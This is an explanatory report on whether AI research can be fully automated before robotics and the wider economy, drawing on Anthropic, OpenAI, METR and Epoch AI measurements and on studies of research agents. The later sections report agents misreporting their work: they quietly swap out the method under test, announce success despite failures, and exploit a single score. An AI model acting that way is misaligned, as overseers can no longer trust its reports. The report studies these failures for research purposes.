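# Can AI research be fully automated before robots and the rest of the economy?

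## What the question asks

AI research here means the research and engineering that improve AI systems, including writing code, running experiments, training models and choosing what to try next. Nearly all of it is done on computers, and frontier work is done at a few companies that build the tools their own staff use. AI systems already do part of this work. If they did all of it, AI could keep improving without waiting for human researchers, perhaps while robots were still unreliable and most businesses had barely changed. Forecasters and economists disagree about whether AI research will be fully automated first. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because people use "automation" to mean different things.

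### Three finishing lines

Full automation of AI research means that AI does every task needed for progress, including choosing problems and judging results, without human help. This is separate from general robotics, which means machines that can do most of the physical work people do, in places that haven't been prepared for them. It is also separate from the use of AI throughout the economy, which happens one industry after another as firms buy systems, reorganize their work and satisfy regulators.

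Reaching one of these lines does not guarantee reaching another. A company could run its research without people and sell the results to customers who take ten years to use them. AI could also spread to every office as an assistant that a person still directs and checks, which would leave every sector only partly automated.

Each line also needs a rule for deciding when AI has crossed it. In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed one for AI research. It would count as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its rate of progress on the relevant benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) would fall by less than 25 per cent. Cotra calls the threshold "pretty arbitrary", and warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast.

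She therefore distinguishes degrees of independence from people. AI reaches *adequacy* in a sector when the sector would still produce something with all the humans removed. No major sector has reached this point yet. Farm machinery raises yields enormously, but without people to operate it, it would stand idle and people would starve. AI reaches *parity* when removing it would slow the sector more than removing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner only makes a computer play worse. The 25 per cent rule is somewhat stricter than parity.

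Cotra guesses that if today's AI agents were left to run an AI company's research alone, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She is not certain, and thinks the moment of adequacy will be hard to spot, since no company would hand over its research to agents that could barely manage it. She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. In her account, AI takes over what she calls AI production only after that. AI production covers the chips, factories, power plants and everything else that AI systems run on. Reaching that milestone requires capable robots and a large part of heavy industry, so it combines parts of the other two finishing lines.

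### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study automation usually divide a job into tasks and ask whether a machine can do each one. In the models that *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) summarises, automation displaces workers from existing tasks, while innovation creates new tasks at which people have the advantage, which restores some demand for workers. AI research already has new tasks of this kind, known as supervision. Somebody has to assign work to the AI agents, correct them, and check and approve what they produce.

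The standard catalogue of tasks in the United States is O\*NET, a database that covers about 1,000 jobs. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues that the database is too coarse for studying the automation of AI research. The closest occupation it lists is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first task, analysing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, describes almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's own list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. One group of tasks, for example, covers monitoring training runs and fixing problems that arise. The list is based on how people work now, which Epoch AI acknowledges is a weakness, because AI systems might make progress in ways very unlike human research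 and might not need some human tasks, such as writing a memo of key takeaways.

The long tail of a job is the many rare, varied or hard-to-check tasks left after machines have taken over the common, routine ones. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* gives a small example, in which an AI agent tried to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. The agent transferred some of the text to one of them and handled the footnotes badly. An article with broken footnotes is not fit to publish, so a person still had to step in. Parts of a long tail may also stay hidden until a system is in use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, which have to encounter failures under real conditions before they can learn from them.

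The last tasks to be automated matter more than their number suggests, because a project can't finish until they are done. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks, done in sequence, that take ten hours each. If AI does nine of them instantly, the project takes 10 hours instead of 100, and making the AI faster at those nine saves no more time. Economists call the task still left to a person a weak link. Some of their models are called "O-ring" models, after the defective gasket involved in the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger (*The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*, 2025). *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example closer to research, in which computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

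The position of the remaining human tasks in the sequence also matters. Task models have generally treated tasks as technologically independent. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the gains from automation depend on how tasks are arranged in a workflow as well as on the share AI can do. For instance, AI can do five automatable tasks in a row with no human attention until the end, but if there are human steps between them, the work has to be handed over at each step.

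Two numbers describe these dependencies. An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent increase in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If a café takes on 1 per cent more staff and serves 0.6 per cent more customers, the elasticity is 0.6. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, gives about the same figure for labour in the whole US economy.

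The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. It is high for butter and margarine, which are interchangeable in most kitchens, and close to zero for car engines and wheels, because a factory that has run out of engines can't use extra wheels instead. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits total output. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. The inputs that matter for AI research are human researchers, AI systems and experimental compute, which is the computing power a company uses to test ideas rather than to train its final product.

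### What AI could do and what it does

A task is automatable if AI could do it as well as a person at no greater cost. It is automated only when AI does it in practice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for research as a whole and notes that people could keep their research jobs after AI became able to do them, because of slow adoption or regulation.

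*Labor market impacts* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, compares the possible use of language models with the actual use of Claude, the company's own model. Outside raters judged that language models could speed up 94 per cent of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, while observed use of Claude covers 33 per cent. Legal constraints, special software, the need for human verification and the limits of the models account for some of the difference. For example, the raters thought a language model could speed up authorising drug refills, but Anthropic had not seen Claude doing it.

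The 94 per cent is the share of these tasks that raters thought a language model, with extra software if needed, could make at least twice as fast. They based this on the abilities of models in early 2023. Speeding up a task this much is far easier than doing it without a person, so the figure does not measure how many of the tasks can be automated. The 33 per cent reflects only the use of one company's products.

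General robotics is judged by what machines can do, while sectoral rollout is judged by what firms do with them. People use both standards for AI research. Cotra's thought experiment of firing the staff tests ability, so a company could pass it while still employing all its researchers.

Most of the available measurements concern ability. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, caution that the existing data are primarily capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice. Two summary measures come up again and again:

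- The *time horizon*, developed by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task, in skilled human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. One could grade a trainee mechanic in the same way, by the longest repair that comes out right half the time. A horizon of two hours refers to how long an expert would need for the job, and the trainee may be quicker or slower.
- The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, much as a decathlon turns ten events into one total.

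Neither measures research directly. Epoch AI points out that the tasks behind METR's time horizon leave out much of what makes research difficult, such as coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. A measure closer to practice is *uplift*, which is how many times more a person or team produces with AI than without it. A translator who uses AI to finish three books in the time one used to take has an uplift of 3.

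### The engineer and the researcher

In AI research, engineers turn ideas into working code and keep experiments running, while researchers decide which ideas to test and whether the results mean anything. Much of the confusion about how close AI research is to automation comes from treating it all as programming. One person often does both kinds of work, but AI may not automate both at the same time. AI researchers interviewed about their own work for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) judged engineering tasks more automatable than coming up with ideas.

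Forecasters often define milestones that separate coding from research taste, the judgement of what is worth trying. The *Timelines Forecast* for the AI 2027 scenario estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. Its definition does not require research taste, although two of the forecasters expect the first such system to have at least as much taste as the median researcher at a leading AI company.

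The two milestones may lie years apart. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" stands for software engineering), published in 2026, predicts that by the end of that year AI will succeed half the time at fairly difficult programming tasks that would take a person years to decades, if the tasks are easy to check and need little new thinking. The same forecaster puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30 per cent, nearly double an earlier estimate. On these figures, AI will probably be writing enormous programs for two years or more while people are still needed for the research.

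### Where the two views come from

The belief that AI research could advance ahead of everything else goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. The famous version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Many quotations drop this condition, though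 Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* keeps it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

Good's machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity before it designs its successor. The modern argument requires only a system that is good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate *narrow* capabilities, which improve AI algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise output in the wider economy. They allow that narrow capabilities might accelerate without broad ones. Narrow capabilities improve algorithmic efficiency, among other things, so that less computation is needed to train a model to a given level of ability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

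They also reject Good's "unquestionably", since new ideas may become harder to find or some scarce input may interrupt the loop. The process is commonly called "recursive self-improvement", but METR observes that writers use the term in different ways. Some apply it to any feedback from AI into its own development, some only to feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, and others only to development that needs no people. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps getting faster even if the outside supply of people and computing power does not grow.

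One view is that AI research will be automated first because it is digital and self-contained. The work consists of code, data and experiments on computers, and the companies that would automate it are the ones that build the AI. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as the narrative of an intelligence explosion followed by an industrial one. The opposing view is that broad automation will come first, because research needs nearly every skill that other work needs, and an AI able to replace researchers completely could already do most other jobs. Erdil and Barnett hold this view about research and development of every kind.

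## How much of an AI researcher's work AI now does

Forecasts that AI research will be fully automated first start from how much of that research AI already does. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published measurements of the work inside their companies. AI now writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems and does large parts of most research tasks there, but people still take part in every area of work that Anthropic has measured. OpenAI describes a similar division, in which people choose tasks and agents carry them out. Both companies describe the work in terms that Epoch AI proposed in June.

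### Epoch AI's six levels

The six categories on Epoch AI's list follow a project from beginning to end. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives them as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Deciding means choosing what to work on, what to continue and where to use resources. Designing means producing research ideas and engineering specifications, and building means turning them into code and datasets. Running includes training, testing, and maintaining the hardware and the service that customers use. Analysing means interpreting the results, and communicating means passing on findings, feedback and decisions.

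Within each category, Epoch AI split a task if it thought AI might take over the parts at very different times. If AI could write all the code for an experiment but could not tell whether the experiment was worth running, a single task called "do an experiment" would get a middling rating that described neither part. Epoch AI tried to be especially fine-grained with tasks that call for research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about them.

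The ratings from 0 to 5 describe how a person and an AI system share a task. Take the monitoring of a training run, in which a model learns from data on a large cluster of chips. Someone has to watch the measurements, notice when something goes wrong and return the run to a healthy state. One such measurement is the loss, which shows how badly the model predicts its training data. A sudden jump in the loss may point to a faulty chip or corrupted data. Applied to this job, the six levels would look roughly like this:

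| Level | Epoch AI's term | Monitoring a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | An engineer watches the graphs and fixes every problem alone. |
| 1 | Marginal | The engineer occasionally asks a chatbot what an error message means. |
| 2 | Assists | AI writes a script that flags unusual readings. The engineer does most of the work and reviews everything. |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI searches the logs and drafts a repair under close direction. The engineer decides whether to pause the run and fits the pieces together. |
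| 4 | Leads | Told to keep the run healthy, AI watches it, diagnoses faults and prepares repairs. The engineer supervises, corrects and approves. |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI keeps the run healthy from start to finish with little or no human involvement. |

Moving from level 3 to level 4 frees much of the engineer's time, but only level 5 lets the company do without the engineer. Even if sixty tasks were at level 5 and one at level 2, for an average of 4.95, every project that included the last task would still have to wait for a person. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and says that forecasting from them would require knowing which tasks AI must take over to set off an intelligence explosion.

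### What Claude does at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that grades its own research on Epoch AI's scale. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means level 4 or above, where Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, so at least 64 per cent was at level 3, where Claude does large pieces under close human direction.

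Claude had not reached level 5 in any part of the work that Anthropic measured. According to Mint, an AI system at that level could find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human help.

Claude may have improved less than the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent suggests. A task counts towards the 26 per cent only once it reaches level 4, so if many tasks were just short of that in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to level 4 within a few months.

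A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic made the index. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It arranged them in a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of which are the most specific kinds of task. Claude then investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

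Claude therefore graded work that Claude had done. If the grader shares the worker's blind spots, it may overrate work that a human expert would have sent back. Written records may also miss human contributions, such as a decision made in conversation to drop a line of research. Either error would make the work look more automated than it is. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and plans to have independent evaluators monitor its key metrics, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*.

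Claude's share of Anthropic's code is much higher than the share of tasks it leads. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent. The 80 per cent figure counts lines that the company can trace to Claude, and it is probably too low because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include files that other software generated. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, including scripts and experimental code.

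Lines of code are a poor measure of research, though. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, which raises Claude's share of the code without replacing any human work. In April 2026, for example, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years.

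Anthropic also repeats one test of research engineering with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

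The size of this 52-fold speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so it does not mean that Anthropic can train its products 52 times faster. Anthropic itself warns against reading it as a real-world gain. Comparing models is more useful, because they all start from the same code. The test also suits AI unusually well, because the AI is given a goal and is scored on time, and a failed attempt has little consequence.

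In another experiment, published in April 2026, Anthropic left more of the research to a group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

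People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents also worked about ten times as many hours as the two researchers, if the researchers worked ordinary weeks. Even so, the agents did much more than write code that someone else had planned. Anthropic thinks the largest remaining gap is in choosing goals, although its models are improving on a test of research judgement.

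### METR's visit to Anthropic

METR compared some of these claims with internal evidence. It worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. It found that research there advances mainly with AI's help rather than through contributions AI makes entirely alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

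Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That conclusion fits an index with a lot of work at levels 3 and 4 and none at level 5.

Even without full automation, AI may already be speeding up AI research considerably. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Infobae reports that METR considered both numbers very uncertain. METR gave little weight to Anthropic staff's own estimates, which ran as high as twelve times their normal speed.

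Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

The August index may also be out of date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it had not yet released. Staff gave their highest estimates of their own productivity for the most capable of the company's internal models. Measurements of products sold to the public may therefore lag behind what happens inside the company.

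### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate and covers only tasks that someone else has defined. People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI hopes to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which would also work under human supervision.

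By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents had run for less total time than its people worked. The median researcher by use used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI's definition of "researcher" here includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

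Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. She stresses that this measures running time and does not show that research output has tripled. Three agents that spend a day pursuing the same mistake still add three agent-workdays. The count can also understate what agents contribute, because an agent that does a person's daily work in ten minutes adds only ten minutes.

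Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a count of agents. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Neither number measures how many researchers the agents could replace.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories, measuring it in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August, agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring many more runs.

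Some of this help used to come from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall during 2026. One team stopped holding them and now spends the time on other improvements. People also posted less often in a main internal channel for technical questions, and OpenAI found no sign that they had moved their questions to another human-run channel.

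High-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens the agents wrote. That share would probably be small even if agents made many of the decisions, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines. OpenAI's plain statement that people still set the priorities is better evidence of who does the planning.

Researchers at OpenAI also ran more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the data began in January 2025. It rose along with use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's computing power also grew greatly over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

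### How often agents need help

OpenAI also measured how often its agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. An AI classifier judged the outcome of each task. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and grouped the rest by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months of the data, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. Agents therefore successfully completed fewer than half of all tasks in that group without intervention.

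METR's tests measure what AI systems can do without human help. A model's 80 per cent horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model is expected to complete 80 per cent of the time. In March 2026 Chan and colleagues put this horizon at 1 hour and 10 minutes for the most advanced model. At the easier standard of 50 per cent, METR later found a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. On that estimate, the model would finish more than half of METR's four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, whereas OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of their tasks of that length without an intervention.

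The need for intervention is consistent with OpenAI's claim to have a research intern, because by "intern" OpenAI means a system that works under human direction. An agent may complete a three-day task with some steering and still fail at a much shorter one. These failures matter more than the longest success to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, because someone has to find them.

Several things could explain why OpenAI's agents did worse alone than METR's tests would suggest. The two figures concern different companies' models, and METR's tasks leave out much of what makes real research difficult. OpenAI also estimated how long a person would need for each task, and an AI system judged whether the agents had succeeded. Researchers also choose what to hand over, and they may give agents harder tasks of the same length as the agents improve, which would hold down the success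 rate. OpenAI's rates therefore describe how agents perform in use, and may understate what they could do with tasks chosen to suit them.

Anthropic's corresponding figures look better than OpenAI's, but comparing them doesn't establish whose agents need less help. In May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, whereas OpenAI sorts them by length, and an open-ended problem can take an expert only an hour. Anthropic also used a Claude model to judge the sessions.

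### What each number counts

The same day's work can look almost fully or only partly automated, depending on what is counted. Suppose a researcher spends two hours choosing an idea and two hours checking the results, while three agents work for four hours each. One agent writes the program, one watches the experiment and one draws the graphs. AI has written 100 per cent of the code and led three of the five tasks, or 60 per cent. The agents have worked 12 hours and the researcher 4, a ratio of three to one. Without the researcher, however, the agents would have had nothing to test, and nobody would know whether to believe the results.

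None of these numbers measures the agents' time horizon, which depends on how long a skilled person would need for a task, not on how long the agents run. Anthropic makes this point in a passage quoted on the website Ftrain. The passage compares a METR horizon of nearly five hours with how long Claude Code works in practice. Even at the 99.9th percentile, Claude's turns lasted only about 42 minutes. Claude also stops to ask questions, and users interrupt it.

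Chan and colleagues treat capability tests, including time horizons, as leading indicators. These tests can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, results vary with the software around the model, and good models soon reach the top of the scale. Most tests also measure AI working alone, whereas researchers usually work with it.

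One proposal for learning what happens in practice is to record how researchers spend their time. Suppose AI takes over the coding and researchers spend the hours they save on checking its work. AI's share of the code would rise just as much as if they had spent those hours on new ideas. Time records would distinguish the two cases and show how much human work remained in each.

Another proposal is to record how much AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as setting the research agenda, starting a large training run or releasing a model. Companies could also keep a list of the actions that AI systems may take without human approval. These records bear more directly on full automation than counts of code or agent-hours, because a company could let AI write all its code and still have a person decide on every training run.

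Two further measures, taken from the company's payroll and accounts, are the number of researchers and computing power's share of total research spending. As AI replaces human labour, the headcount should fall or computing power's share should rise. But either can change for other reasons. A company may hire more researchers because AI has made each of them more productive, or spend more on computing power because it is training a larger model. Because none of their fourteen measures tracks automation perfectly, Chan and colleagues recommend reading them together.

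Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures already overlap with some of these proposals. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), both companies report on productivity and on how their staff use agents, and OpenAI also reports success and intervention rates. Neither company has said what level of any of these measures would lead it to limit the automation.

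## Why people still supervise the work

People supervise AI research by choosing the problem, correcting an agent when it goes wrong midway, checking the result before anyone relies on it, and authorising actions that could do serious damage, such as giving an agent access to the internet. Each kind of supervision exists for a different reason, so AI systems could stop needing one kind years before another.

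Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a new training method makes a model worse at arithmetic. She chose that question instead of a dozen others. She steps in when the agent spends an afternoon studying a faulty graph. When it names a cause, she reruns the decisive experiment. If the fix requires changing the company's main training run, somebody has to approve it.

The researcher could stop choosing questions only if an agent picked them as well as she does, and could stop correcting it only if it recognised its own dead ends. She could stop checking its results once the company had a reliable test that the agent could not cheat. The agent would still need permission to act until the company trusted it with its access. More skill doesn't guarantee that trust, because a more capable agent can also do more harm.

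### Choosing the problem

Anthropic tested a small part of this judgement using records of sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher's next step or the tested model's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, beat it 64 per cent of the time.

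The test favours the models, because Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher's choice could be improved. It also tried 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Real research contains both kinds of moment. If they were equally common, and the 20 per cent figure applied to Mythos Preview, the judge would prefer its suggestion about 42 per cent of the time. The judge would prefer its suggestions more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the moments were ones at which the researcher's choice could be improved.

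The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either number alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. But the test covers only the next step in an investigation that a person had already chosen. Deciding what a team should work on next quarter is harder to test, because the consequences may take months to appear. It may also be harder for models to learn. Trehan and Chopra (2026) point out in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* that the scientific literature rarely records failed attempts, so models have few examples of researchers deciding what not to pursue.

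However, AI might not need to match human researchers' taste. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that agents could make up for poor taste by running many experiments and finding by trial and error what a good researcher would have guessed. This requires cheap experiments and a clear way to tell which ones worked.

### Correcting an agent midway

An agent working alone on a long project has to notice when an approach is failing and do something about it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this on two research questions whose answers nobody had yet published. Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that analyses tables has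 drifted from the data the model was built for.

For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and time on graphics chips for its experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agent's papers as reviewers. They gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the paper on tables 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

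The agents handled nearly all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software bug for them. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. had asked for predictions wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those the human authors had started with.

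The agents went wrong when their early experiments gave disappointing results. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, based on small tests, with 110 hours left. It then argued that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that agent's paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to a general impossibility "a huge leap".

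AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewing tool never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a different approach, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A supervisor might have rescued either project with a single instruction, such as to repeat the first experiment on a larger set of real data. By design, nobody gave such advice, although the organisers extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

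Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex software. This agent found real-world data, which was an improvement, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again made no novel contribution.

The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the study. These weaknesses cast more doubt on the exact grades than on the agents' failure to change course, which is recorded in their logs.

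Trehan and Chopra had seen similar failures in older models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. They tried to take four machine-learning ideas from proposal to finished paper with as little human help as possible, and three of the attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper on why one detection method can fail to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required first authors to be AI systems, accepted the paper as one of 48 from 254 valid submissions.

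One of the failed projects was meant to combine a learned simulation of an environment with a particular planning method. When training proved too slow, the coding agent substituted a simpler standard technique, which removed the idea the experiment was supposed to test. The agents also went ahead with one comparison even though the standard method they were comparing against was performing 95 per cent below its established level. They tended to announce success despite obvious failures. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had nearly the opposite fault, giving up promising claims too early, so a supervisor can't correct every system in the same way.

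People also did more in these four attempts than the word "autonomous" implies. They consulted researchers who had written earlier papers before deciding which ideas to pursue, stopped most of the failing experiments and helped edit the final text. Even in the successful project, the agents failed to flag some meaningless output until a person stepped in.

Anthropic says that in everyday use its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, including on the most open-ended tasks. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one intervention. An agent could do without people's help if it reliably abandoned a failing approach while it still had time and money to try another.

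### When the problem comes with a score

Agents have done much better on projects where every attempt receives a score. Anthropic has run two such studies of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In the first, the April 2026 experiment, Claude agents used a weak AI model to teach a stronger one and closed far more of the performance gap than two human researchers did.

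Anthropic used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and access to a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored its ideas. The researchers gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps also hurt their progress badly.

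The researchers chose the problem because it had a single objective measure of success, and they acknowledge that most alignment problems are much less neat. Their technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), concludes that automating "this kind of research" is already practical. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics, closing 94 per cent of the gap, but it closed only 47 per cent on coding. On Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, it brought no statistically significant improvement. Agents that optimise for a single score tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

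The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, partly answered that objection. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, the agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and data, trained a model and tested it on several public benchmarks. They closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, and their best methods still worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

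The agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap on deception. Six experienced safety researchers, among 28 in the study, closed an average of 20 per cent. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their methods after seeing a score, while Claude made more than 150 attempts at reducing deception in a single run. Anthropic therefore does not treat the result as a direct contest between people and AI.

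Anthropic also tried the approach on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the same paper, reports that giving the agents experienced researchers' ideas to start from did not improve their results. So agents may not need people to suggest methods once people have set the target. But the agents refined known techniques more than they invented new ones. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods they proposed used one published technique. People also chose the ten failures, the benchmarks and the rule against damaging a model's other abilities.

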